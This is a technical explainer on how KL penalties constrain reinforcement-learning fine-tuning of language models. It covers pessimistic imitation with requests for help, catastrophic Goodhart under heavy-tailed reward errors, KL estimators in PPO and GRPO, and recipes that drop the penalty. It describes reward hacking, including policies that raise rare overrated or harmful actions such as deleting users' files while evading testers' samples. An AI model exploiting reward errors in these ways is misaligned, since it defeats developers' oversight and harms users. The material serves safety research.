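The researchers acknowledge another gap between the theorem and the experiment. In the theorem, reward-seeking itself has a short description, whereas silence in the experiment was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn reward. They consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to show the full predicted failure. They did confirm that an agent can redirect a base model into a simple, unhelpful pattern and then keep to it with little additional KL divergence.

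Solomonoff induction is also impossible to run. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and cite an argument by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. They acknowledge that results about this ideal may not carry over to real systems, which is why they ran the experiment.

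### Using the lowest plausible probability

The proposed remedy changes the imitator and keeps the KL constraint. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probabilities of actions. At each step it ranks the candidate models by their current weight. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the developer chooses. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these plausible models gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

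Suppose three models of the technicians remain plausible:

| | Weight | Archive | Ask which files matter | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 9% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Model C | 1% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Bayesian average | | 88.7% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| Lowest probability | | 50% | 10% | 0% |

The Bayesian average gives deletion a small probability because one unlikely model does. A policy that always deletes therefore has a divergence of only 5.5 nats from the average, which is within a budget of 10, but its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite. That imitator calls a technician 40% of the time, or 10% if the developer raises α enough to exclude Model C.

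One inequality makes this work. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the plausible set, then pessimistic(a) ≤ trusted(a) for every action, since a minimum cannot exceed any of its members. A smaller denominator makes every log-ratio larger, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{pessimistic}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{trusted}).$$

Any policy whose divergence from the pessimistic imitator is within a given budget is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrators, so it no longer matters that the divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Similarly, a cap on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the imitator's also applies to their ratio to the demonstrators'. Cohen and colleagues describe this change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

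If the true model is on the list and α is less than δ times its prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ it stays in the plausible set at every step. Even then, the inequality restores only the protection that a perfect base model would have given. That protection is absolute for actions that demonstrators never take but weak for those they take rarely.

A small budget may also rule out every policy. In the example, a policy that behaves exactly like Model A diverges from the pessimistic imitator by 0.53 nats, even if Model A is right. The paper therefore lets the trained agent decline to act as well, ideally handing the decision to a person.

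### How often it would ask for help

In a toy test by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, an imitator with about half a million candidate models of a human travel agent learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which needed a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time, so requests for help must eventually become rare. They show too that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, its probability under the imitator is limited. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation learning, this one doesn't assume that the environment resets after a mistake.

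"Eventually" can be a very long time if the list contains every program. Suppose the shortest program for the true demonstrator has 1,000 bits. To keep it in the set with 99% confidence, α has to be below about 2^−1,007. Even after the data have singled out this program, the set must then also include any rival that is up to about 1,000 bits longer and fits the data equally well. Two such rivals copy the demonstrator until the current step, after which one always archives and the other always deletes. Specifying the step and the switch takes far fewer than 1,000 bits. No action has a positive probability under both rivals, so the imitator would ask for help at practically every step of any realistic lifetime.

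The toy test avoided this because its half a million models had no such switches. A language model that asked a person for help before every sentence would be safe mainly because the person was doing the work. A shorter list of models makes the imitator more useful, but the guarantee then depends on whether the developer included the true demonstrator. This trade-off seems a more serious obstacle than computing time.

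Another reader of the original paper complained that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself, and that a superhuman system needs a more direct definition of good and bad. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this. They offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but not to the best possible performance. A KL budget lets an agent improve somewhat on the demonstrators by choosing their best moves much more often than they do. But the pessimistic constraint rules out anything the demonstrators would never do, including proposing a cure that none of them would have thought to propose, as well as causing a catastrophe.

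A third suggestion was to check behaviour at several scales, so that both the individual tokens of a conversation and a summary of it would have to look normal. The silent teacher would presumably fail the summary check. But if the same base model is the standard for both checks, the summary check adds no stricter limit, because by the data-processing inequality the KL between summaries cannot exceed the KL between whole conversations. The summary check could help if developers had a separate, more accurate model of normal summaries, or if they set a tighter budget for summaries than for wording.

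A commenter on the forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* thinks the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term aims, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. This intuition is untested, but it fits the theory, since each paragraph can be a likely continuation of the one before even if people would never have started on such a plan.

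### Attempts to make pessimism practical

Cohen and colleagues left open how to approximate their imitator. They suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be progress. But where catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. Models trained on the same data with the same methods tend to miss the same possibilities. If every model gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.1%, taking the minimum across the models still gives 0.1%.

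One could search for the most damaging model instead of listing the models. Michael Cohen imagined an adversary that does this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an earlier forum post about a pessimistic reinforcement learner. The adversary looks for a simple model of the world that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look foolish. For imitation, it would look for a simple model of the demonstrator that fits the record but gives the planned action a very low probability. The protection would then depend on how well the adversary searches.

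Consensus sampling is the closest method to the pessimistic imitator that people can already run. Kalai and colleagues' algorithm has a parameter for the number of models assumed safe. If that number is one and the algorithm makes a single attempt, it produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. With the remaining probability, it gives no answer, where the pessimistic imitator would call for help. It takes the minimum over whole answers, which is less conservative than multiplying the minimums at each step. But with this setting, one malicious model can make it refuse every time.

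Some ways of reducing refusals would defeat the purpose of pessimistic imitation. In one version of the method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, after the last failed attempt, the algorithm tosses a coin and either gives no answer or returns one of the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. A pessimistic imitator that did this would sometimes act when the models disagree, instead of asking a person.

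*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also uses requests for help, but without an imitator. Its agent, which can make irreversible mistakes, asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar states. Under standard assumptions for this kind of learning, both its shortfall in reward and its number of requests grow more slowly than time, so it becomes increasingly self-sufficient. A list of arbitrary programs doesn't allow this transfer between similar states, because two nearly identical situations can then have completely different right answers.

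In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use a Bayesian agent's reluctance to rule things out to make it cautious. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes rewards could be as low as −L. Whenever a simple event happens for the first time, the agent's mixture includes models in which all later rewards are −L. If L is large, the expected value falls below a fixed threshold and a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for a constant C, the optimising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. If the mentors have short programs, E can be "an action that no mentor would take", which gives nearly the same guarantee as pessimistic imitation.

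The agent otherwise maximises expected reward, with no penalty for leaving a base model. It learns to do about as well as its best mentor while spending a shrinking share of its time under a mentor's control. But that share may start to shrink too late to matter, because the guarantee also applies to the event "this is step t", which has a shorter description than almost any real catastrophe. An L large enough to prevent the catastrophe therefore also forces a mentor to act at every step whose number is simpler to describe than the catastrophe, which probably includes every step of a realistic lifetime. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent is not computable, that it avoids good new events along with bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint. They leave experiments to future work.

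An agent can also use plausible models to check actions just before it takes them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) seek an upper bound on the probability that an action violates a safety specification, allowing for different plausible hypotheses about the world. This could permit actions that no demonstrator would take, provided they are safe under those hypotheses. But someone has to write the specification, whereas pessimistic imitation needs only demonstrators who avoid the harm.

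Developers can also make the reward model itself pessimistic, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. Policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than policies trained without one when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when it was pessimistic. With the pessimistic reward model, the policies trained without the penalty performed well despite a large KL divergence from the base model. This suggests that the penalty can exclude good policies once the reward model no longer overrates bad ones. The comparison measured how often the policies' answers won against others, so it doesn't show whether the pessimistic reward model would also give a low score to a catastrophe absent from its training data.

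## When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed

The reward can be wrong even if the base model copies the trusted policy perfectly. How much a KL penalty helps then depends on how large the errors can be and how quickly larger ones become rarer under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues study this by writing a response's proxy reward as its true value plus an error.

Let G(t) be the probability that the reward exceeds t under the base policy. The reward is *heavy-tailed* if G(t) falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^{at}G(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and so is any power law, such as G(t) = 1/t³. The reward is *light-tailed* if G(t) falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution.

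### Large rewards for almost no divergence

Suppose G(t) = 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average reward is then 1.5, and rewards above a threshold t average 1.5t. A trained policy could copy the base policy except for raising the probability of a reward above t from 1/t³ to 10/t. If it keeps the base policy's proportions on each side of the threshold, its KL is exactly the minimum in the two-outcome bound:

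| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | Trained probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.151 | 15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00029 | 15 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000004 | 15 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for every target reward and every positive KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget exceeds the target.

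The proof also shows why the exponential tail is the dividing line. Giving rewards above t a probability of c/t adds at least about c to the average reward and, for large t, requires a divergence of about (c/t)·ln(1/G(t)) nats. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/G(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero. Under an exponential tail, G(t) = e^{−t}, the divergence approaches c nats, which is 10 nats in the example. Under a normal distribution, it grows without limit.

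One can extend the result to language models by multiplying the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions of texts then equals the KL divergence between their distributions of rewards. A policy can produce the new distribution one token at a time because adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

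If the true value is light-tailed under the base policy, a KL close to zero keeps its average close to the base level, even though the proxy reward can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. But the policy in the second row makes some responses ten trillion times as likely. If those responses are disastrous, an assistant handling a million requests a day would cause about ten disasters a day.

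Such a policy is hard to detect from its behaviour. A tester who sampled 10,000 responses from the policy in the second row would have a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary ones.

With a fixed penalty, there is no best policy, because the formula for it multiplies each base probability by e^{r/β}, and under a heavy tail the average of that factor is infinite for every β. The result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues note that the low-KL policies are only one family of high scorers, and that reward and divergence could both grow, possibly with true value growing too. They consider failure more likely when the trainer caps the KL or adjusts β to hold it at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once rare, overrated responses supply almost all the reward, letting ordinary responses get worse reduces the reward very little, and the divergence can be used for still more overrated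 responses.

They also caused a failure on purpose. They trained the small language model Pythia 1B with a KL target of 0.5 nats and added a heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" too often. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The KL target did not prevent this, but the failure was much easier to see than the one in the theorem, where almost every response looks normal.

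### When errors are light-tailed and independent

The same paper has a positive theorem. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's average true value grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Independence matters because e^{(value + error)/β} splits into a factor for the value and a factor for the error. The policy therefore favours valuable responses as strongly as it would if the reward had no error. (For tails that are exactly exponential, the theorem needs a qualification, because no best policy exists once β is small enough.)

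Suppose the true value is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error is normal with standard deviation 2. At β = 0.5, the best policy's divergence is 10 nats. Its average proxy reward rises by 10, of which 8 is error and 2 is a real improvement in the responses, equal to two standard deviations of true value.

The pattern is similar if one keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold. When a sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is large. If the error has the heavier tail, a very high score therefore indicates a large error and gives almost no information about the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the average true value returns to its base level as the threshold rises, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separately proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an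 application to value alignment* that the tail of the error determines whether optimising too hard is useless or harmful.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits of best-of-N sampling as N grows, when true value is bounded and the error is independent. With normal errors, the chosen response approaches the best possible value. With heavy-tailed errors, its average value eventually falls back to that of a random response. With exponential-tailed errors, its average value levels off between these two limits. For two-sided exponential noise of scale b, it levels off at exactly the value that KL-penalised training on the *true* reward would reach with β = b.

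### When the error depends on the value

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the error depends on the true value. The true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with a value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other responses get no error. The proxy is right on average at every true value, and neither the values nor the errors are heavy-tailed. But a true value above 10 is extremely rare, so nearly all responses that score above 10 have values between −1 and 1 and large errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the responses above it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a response worth nearly 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than a response worth 0.

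A KL penalty has the same weakness when wrong answers get more variable scores than right ones. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3 for wrong ones. The best policy reweights each answer by e^{r/β}, which averages e^{μ/β + σ²/(2β²)} for normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^{−1/β + 0.345/β²}, which roughly halves them at β = 0.5 but makes them almost 40 times higher at β = 0.2. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives the same condition for best-of-N. By its formula, the highest wrong scores match the highest right scores at about 260 samples.

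Optimisation can also make the outcome worse. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed and vary most among the worst responses, best-of-N ends up choosing the worst. In one simulation where such errors made selection fail, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a heavy-tailed case in which true value is never negative and averages 1, and the worst responses tend to have the largest errors. If the error's tail falls as 1/t³, keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 100 reduces the average true value to about one millionth. With an independent error that has the same tail, the average would stay near 1. But dependence is not always harmful. The paper also shows that when value and error are jointly normal and value varies more, average true value rises without limit as the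 threshold rises, whatever the correlation.

### What measurements of reward models show

A reward model with limited context can receive only finitely many texts, so strictly speaking its scores can't have a heavy tail. The practical question is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes those scores well up to very large values.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random strings were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random strings had more extreme values than a normal distribution would, but it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues concluded that Starling's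 reward is probably light-tailed for text from a realistic base model, because Llama is far more realistic than a generator of random tokens. This suggests that the reward's errors are light-tailed too, unless heavy tails in the error and the true value happen to cancel.

A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000. Suppose one text in a million gets a mistaken score of 1,000. The sample would contain no such text 98% of the time. Yet a policy could raise the share of these texts to 1%, adding 10 to its average reward, while diverging from the base model by only 0.08 nats. Gui and colleagues point out more generally that no finite sample can rule out a heavy tail made up of events too rare to appear in it.

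The search for high-scoring token strings described earlier looked further into the tail of the reward distribution. Starling gave the best string a score of 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts. Writing that string 1% of the time, at the divergence of 13.35 nats already mentioned, would raise the average reward by only 0.026. If scores are roughly normal, a policy could use the same divergence to make ordinary good responses more likely and raise the average by about five standard deviations. A policy would gain almost nothing by using the string, so the search found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart.

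But, as they acknowledge, it covered a tiny part of more than 10^2,000 possible strings. It also provides no evidence about larger groups of overrated texts that the base model is more likely to write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger search and found meaningless texts that a top-ranked reward model scored at 33.6 and 43.8 on average, against 17.5 for good reference answers. Those errors are large for that model, but far smaller than the thousands or millions in the power-law example.

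Few later papers have measured tails, and they do not all use "heavy" in the same sense. *Best-of-Tails* estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found wide variation. However, it scaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and used "heavy" for prompts with many responses near the top of that scale. Rewards bounded in this way cannot be heavy-tailed in the sense of Kwa and colleagues.

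Developers may find it more useful to check whether the highest-scoring responses are good. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score were better than average. All six exceptions were in code generation, where the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. A reward model can therefore have well-behaved scores on chat and still give its highest scores to bad answers on another task.

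### What other measures change

The chi-squared bound on average harm also applies to reward. The average reward can rise by at most the square root of the product of χ² and the reward's variance under the base policy, so limiting χ² limits the gain whenever that variance is finite. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a general inequality that yields a slightly looser version, with 1 + χ² in place of χ².

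In the power-law example, the variance is 0.75. As the threshold rises from 1,000 to a million to a billion, the KL shrinks towards zero, but chi-squared rises from 100,000 to 100 million to 100 billion. Capping chi-squared at 1.78, which is enough to let a good action's probability rise from 10% to 50%, would limit the rise in average reward to 1.2. A fixed chi-squared penalty also works, since no policy can then beat the base policy's penalised score by more than the variance divided by 2β.

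The chi-squared penalty loses this protection if the reward's variance is infinite. Raising the probability of rewards above t from t^{−k} to c/t gives a chi-squared divergence of about c²t^{k−2}, which grows with t if k is above 2. If k is between 1 and 2, the base model's average reward is still finite, but the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, so chi-squared fails just as KL does. Rényi divergences of higher order cover these cases. By Hölder's inequality, bounding the divergence of order α limits the trained policy's average reward if the reward's absolute moment of order α/(α−1) is finite under the base model. For k = 1.5, any order above 3 is enough.

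A ratio cap limits the average reward as long as the reward has a finite average under the base policy. In the power-law example, a cap of 5 allows the average reward to rise by at most 1.07. A 0.2-quantilizer achieves this maximum by sampling from the top fifth of responses. If the errors are independent of the responses' value, even heavy-tailed errors leave the top fifth at least as good on average as the base policy's responses, because a more valuable response needs a smaller error to reach the top fifth. If the errors depend on the value, this argument fails, but the ratio cap still limits hidden costs.

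*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on average reward for every Rényi order above 1. It covers tails that fall like e^{−t^θ}, including heavy ones with θ below 1, but not power laws. The constants are so large that, at order 2 with θ = 0.5, the theorem allows a gain of about 335 times the reward's scale even when the divergence is zero. The variance bound is more useful in that case, and it still applies because every tail the theorem covers has a finite variance.

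Their experiments are more informative. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. To make the training reward heavy-tailed, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. The stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. Part of this difference may come from the strength of the penalty, because all the runs used β = 1 and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies. The experiments also did not measure how often the models took rare, harmful actions. Raising scores to a power in this way preserves their order, so it would not have affected a quantilizer or best-of-N.

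### Noticing extreme rewards, or bounding them

One objection to the theorem is that training is unlikely to find such a policy, and that someone would probably notice if it did. In the power-law example, a training run that samples 100 million responses from the base policy has about a 10% chance of producing even one reward above 1,000, and almost no chance of producing one above a million. If training did reach the policy in the second row, 100 million samples from it would include about 1,000 with rewards above a million. A tester who reads a few thousand responses would probably miss them, but a simple check of the reward log would find them.

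This is a good reason to log rewards and investigate outliers, and it makes ordinary training unlikely to produce the most extreme policies in the theorem. It gives less protection when smaller errors lead gradually to larger ones. In the experiment with "the", every extra use of the word could earn a little more reward, so training didn't depend on sampling an extreme reward by chance. The log also wouldn't help if a capable model worked out which untried action would earn an enormous reward and took it for the first time after deployment.

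The simplest remedy is to bound the reward, and Kwa and colleagues agree that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1. But the level of the bound matters. If a developer clips the power-law reward at 1,000, a policy can still raise its average reward by about 10 with a divergence of 0.151 nats. If the developer clips it at 10, about the same divergence lets the policy raise the share of responses that get the top score from 0.1% to 5%, which adds only about 0.4 to the average.

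Some training algorithms already limit the effect of outliers. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Zhang, Li and colleagues used, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four, even an infinitely high reward counts as only about 1.7 standard deviations above average. But the other three responses then each count as about 0.6 below average, so training ignores any difference in quality between them. The KL-penalised runs still collapsed despite this scaling.

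Bounding the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward, which has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits. The loss of information is worst for catastrophes. If the lowest possible reward is −10, a disaster that deserves −1,000,000 counts as −10, and the agent will accept a 1% chance of it in return for a certain gain of little more than 0.1. A developer can avoid this by clipping only high rewards, which still prevents unlimited gains from overrated responses but leaves the penalty for disasters intact wherever the reward model detects them.

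A bounded reward can still be wrong by enough to make a rare action common. With β = 0.1, an undeserved reward advantage of 1.38 raises an action's probability from one in a million to 50%, and a reward clipped to between −1 and 1 allows an advantage of up to 2.

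## What the penalty does in the training of language models

The ceilings and best policies described so far are derived by assuming that the divergence is known and that training finds the optimum. But nobody can compute the KL between two language models exactly over whole texts, because there are too many possible texts. Training programs estimate it from a sample of the model's texts and compute their updates from the same sample, so the penalty in a real training run can differ from the one in the formula.

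### Estimating KL from sampled text

The simplest estimate, known as k1, is the log-ratio of a sampled token's two probabilities, ln(trained/base). Its average over samples from the trained policy is the reverse KL. Single values can be negative, and they vary a lot. The training algorithm GRPO made another estimate popular, k3, which is never negative:

$$k_3 = u - 1 - \ln u,\qquad u=\frac{\text{base}(a)}{\text{trained}(a)}.$$

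The average of u under the trained policy is the sum of the base model's probabilities, which is 1. The extra terms u − 1 therefore cancel on average, and k3 has the same mean as k1. In the disk-space example where training raised deletion from 0.1% to 10%, a single sampled action gives these estimates:

| Sampled action | Trained probability | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 80% | −0.118 | 0.007 |
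| Ask | 10% | 0.010 | 0.00005 |
| Delete | 10% | 4.605 | 3.615 |
| Average | | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.41 | 1.08 |

Here k3 varies less than k1, which is the usual reason for choosing it. It fails when the trained policy has almost stopped doing something that the base model does often. In the earlier example, the assistant warned before emptying a folder on 5% of requests before training, and on one in 420,000 after training. The true KL is 0.051 nats, and k1 gives almost exactly that on every request without a warning. On the same requests k3 gives 0.0013, and on a request with a warning it gives about 21,000. A batch of a few thousand requests will nearly always contain no warnings, so k3 will estimate a KL about 40 times too low.

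*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem in a real model, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Most of the estimators tested gave a KL of 6.76, but one that is algebraically equivalent to k3 showed noticeable bias and high variance. The cause was a few negative reviews that the base model was likely to write and the trained model almost never wrote. The paper also studies an estimator that sums over every possible next token at each position instead of using only the token drawn. This removes the randomness of drawing a token at each position, but the preceding text is still sampled.

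### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An unbiased estimate of the KL does not guarantee an unbiased update. Changing the model's weights changes the average of an estimate k in two ways, because the estimate changes for each fixed sample and the samples themselves change:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[k\,\nabla \ln \text{trained}(a)].$$

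Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as RLHF with PPO traditionally does, keeps only the second term. Adding it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as GRPO does, keeps only the first, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step.

When k1 is in the loss, the first term averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one, so their changes cancel. The penalty then adds noise without restraining the policy. When k3 is in the loss, the gradient on a sampled token is (1 − u)∇ln trained(a). The "1" averages to zero for the same reason, leaving −Σ base(a)∇ln trained(a), the gradient of forward KL. The common GRPO setting therefore logs an estimate of reverse KL, but its updates penalize forward KL, token by token.

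Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked through these cases and tested them by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics:

| Estimate | Where it goes | What the update penalises, on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
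| k3 | Loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

The collapse in the third row happens because the penalty can drive the policy further from the base model. If a token is likely under the base model but the policy has almost stopped picking it, u is huge, so the policy receives a huge penalty on the rare occasions when it does pick the token.

With β = 0.05, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward as the default. They did not measure harmful actions, where the direction of KL matters more than it does in mathematics. In the earlier comparison, the best policy took a one-in-a-million action 0.015% of the time under reverse KL and 80% under forward KL. A developer who relies on the reverse-KL formula for safety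 should therefore check which penalty the training code applies.

### Actions that training never samples

The code estimates the divergence only from text that the model has written, whichever estimate it uses. An action with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. Lambert plots a reinforcement learning run of about a million episodes on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. A run of that size has a 63% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million action at least once, and a 0.1% chance of sampling a one-in-a-billion action.

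Until the action appears in training, neither the reward nor the penalty acts on it directly. A mistaken reward therefore can't reinforce it, but the penalty also isn't what keeps it rare. When the action first appears, the penalty on it may be close to zero, because the penalty depends on how much more likely the action has become than under the base model, and its probability may have barely changed. If training then makes the action 100 times as likely as under the base model, k1 is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reward.

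Summing over all possible next tokens would include rare tokens in every estimate, but with very little weight. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 0.000014 nats to the divergence. A catastrophe may also begin with ordinary tokens in a situation that training never reached, and no estimator covers that case.

How training changes the probability of an unsampled action depends on generalisation. A language model uses the same weights for all its outputs, so updates from ordinary text also change the probabilities of text that was never sampled. Suppose the disk-space assistant deletes temporary files in 1% of requests, and in one out of 10,000 of those cases it also deletes the user's own files. The overall rate of this serious mistake is one in a million. Training then rewards deleting temporary files, and the assistant comes to do so in 90% of requests.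 If it still deletes the user's files in one out of 10,000 of those cases, the mistake becomes 90 times as frequent, although no sample containing it ever earned a reward. The KL is 3.8 nats, all of it from the change in how often the assistant deletes temporary files. About nine of the next 100,000 samples will contain the mistake, and if the proxy reward favours it, training can now reinforce it directly.

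The penalty may help in the same indirect way, because discouraging changes on the texts it covers may also discourage the weight changes that would make a rare action common. How well this works is an empirical question that the theorems about KL budgets don't answer.

### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known early measurements concern average quality. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied training against a learned "proxy" reward model, using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates their result, the gold reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, peaks, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps improving.

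The square root fits the earlier formula for normally distributed rewards, in which a divergence of KL nats allows the reward to rise by σ√(2·KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The curve later falls because the proxy's error comes to dominate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the curve and its peak must depend on how many human comparisons went into the reward model, so a KL budget that suits one reward model may be far too large for another.

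KL is an incomplete measure of how much a policy has overoptimised. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, again with a gold reward model as the judge. They compared an ordinary KL penalty with *reference resets*, which periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the current policy. For a Pythia model with one billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62% to 78%, which no choice of β for the ordinary penalty could match. Resets did clearly better in three of the four models tested and about equally well in the fourth.

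Resets weaken the penalty's protection against rare harmful actions. Each period of training multiplies an action's odds by e^{Δ/β}, so the best policy after i periods is the same as the best policy under a penalty of β/i toward the original model, as Ackermann and colleagues note. With a reward advantage of 0.5 and β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million action could reach 0.015% in the first period, 2.2% in the second and 77% in the third. Resets improved the summaries by changing the path that training took, which does not help if the reward favours the harmful action.

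### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, many developers now use no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, removed it in March. It argued that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the starting point, whereas a model learning to reason at length can move a long way, so the restriction "is not necessary". To address reward hacking, it replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. Two months later *QwenLong-L1* (2025), a recipe for reasoning over long documents, dropped the penalty to encourage exploration and said that removing it was already common advice.

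The GLM-5 team removed the penalty for another reason, "to accelerate RL improvement", according to Lambert. He and his colleagues tested a small KL penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

Lambert thinks that developers of agents now worry about a different kind of drift, between the policy in training and the one that generated its data. Long tasks, delayed updates and small numerical differences between programs let the two drift apart. In TMax, training was stable when tasks took fewer than five turns and became less stable beyond ten. New methods, such as the total variation limit of Qi and colleagues, control this gap but don't limit how far the policy can eventually move from the model it started as.

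A policy can stay close to the original model even without the penalty. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, and Lambert describes evidence that, among the many ways to solve a new task, it tends to find one close to the original model. In a visual navigation task whose rules changed between training and testing, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning on examples cut it to 1.3%. A reward that favours a harmful action could still override the tendency to stay close to the original model.

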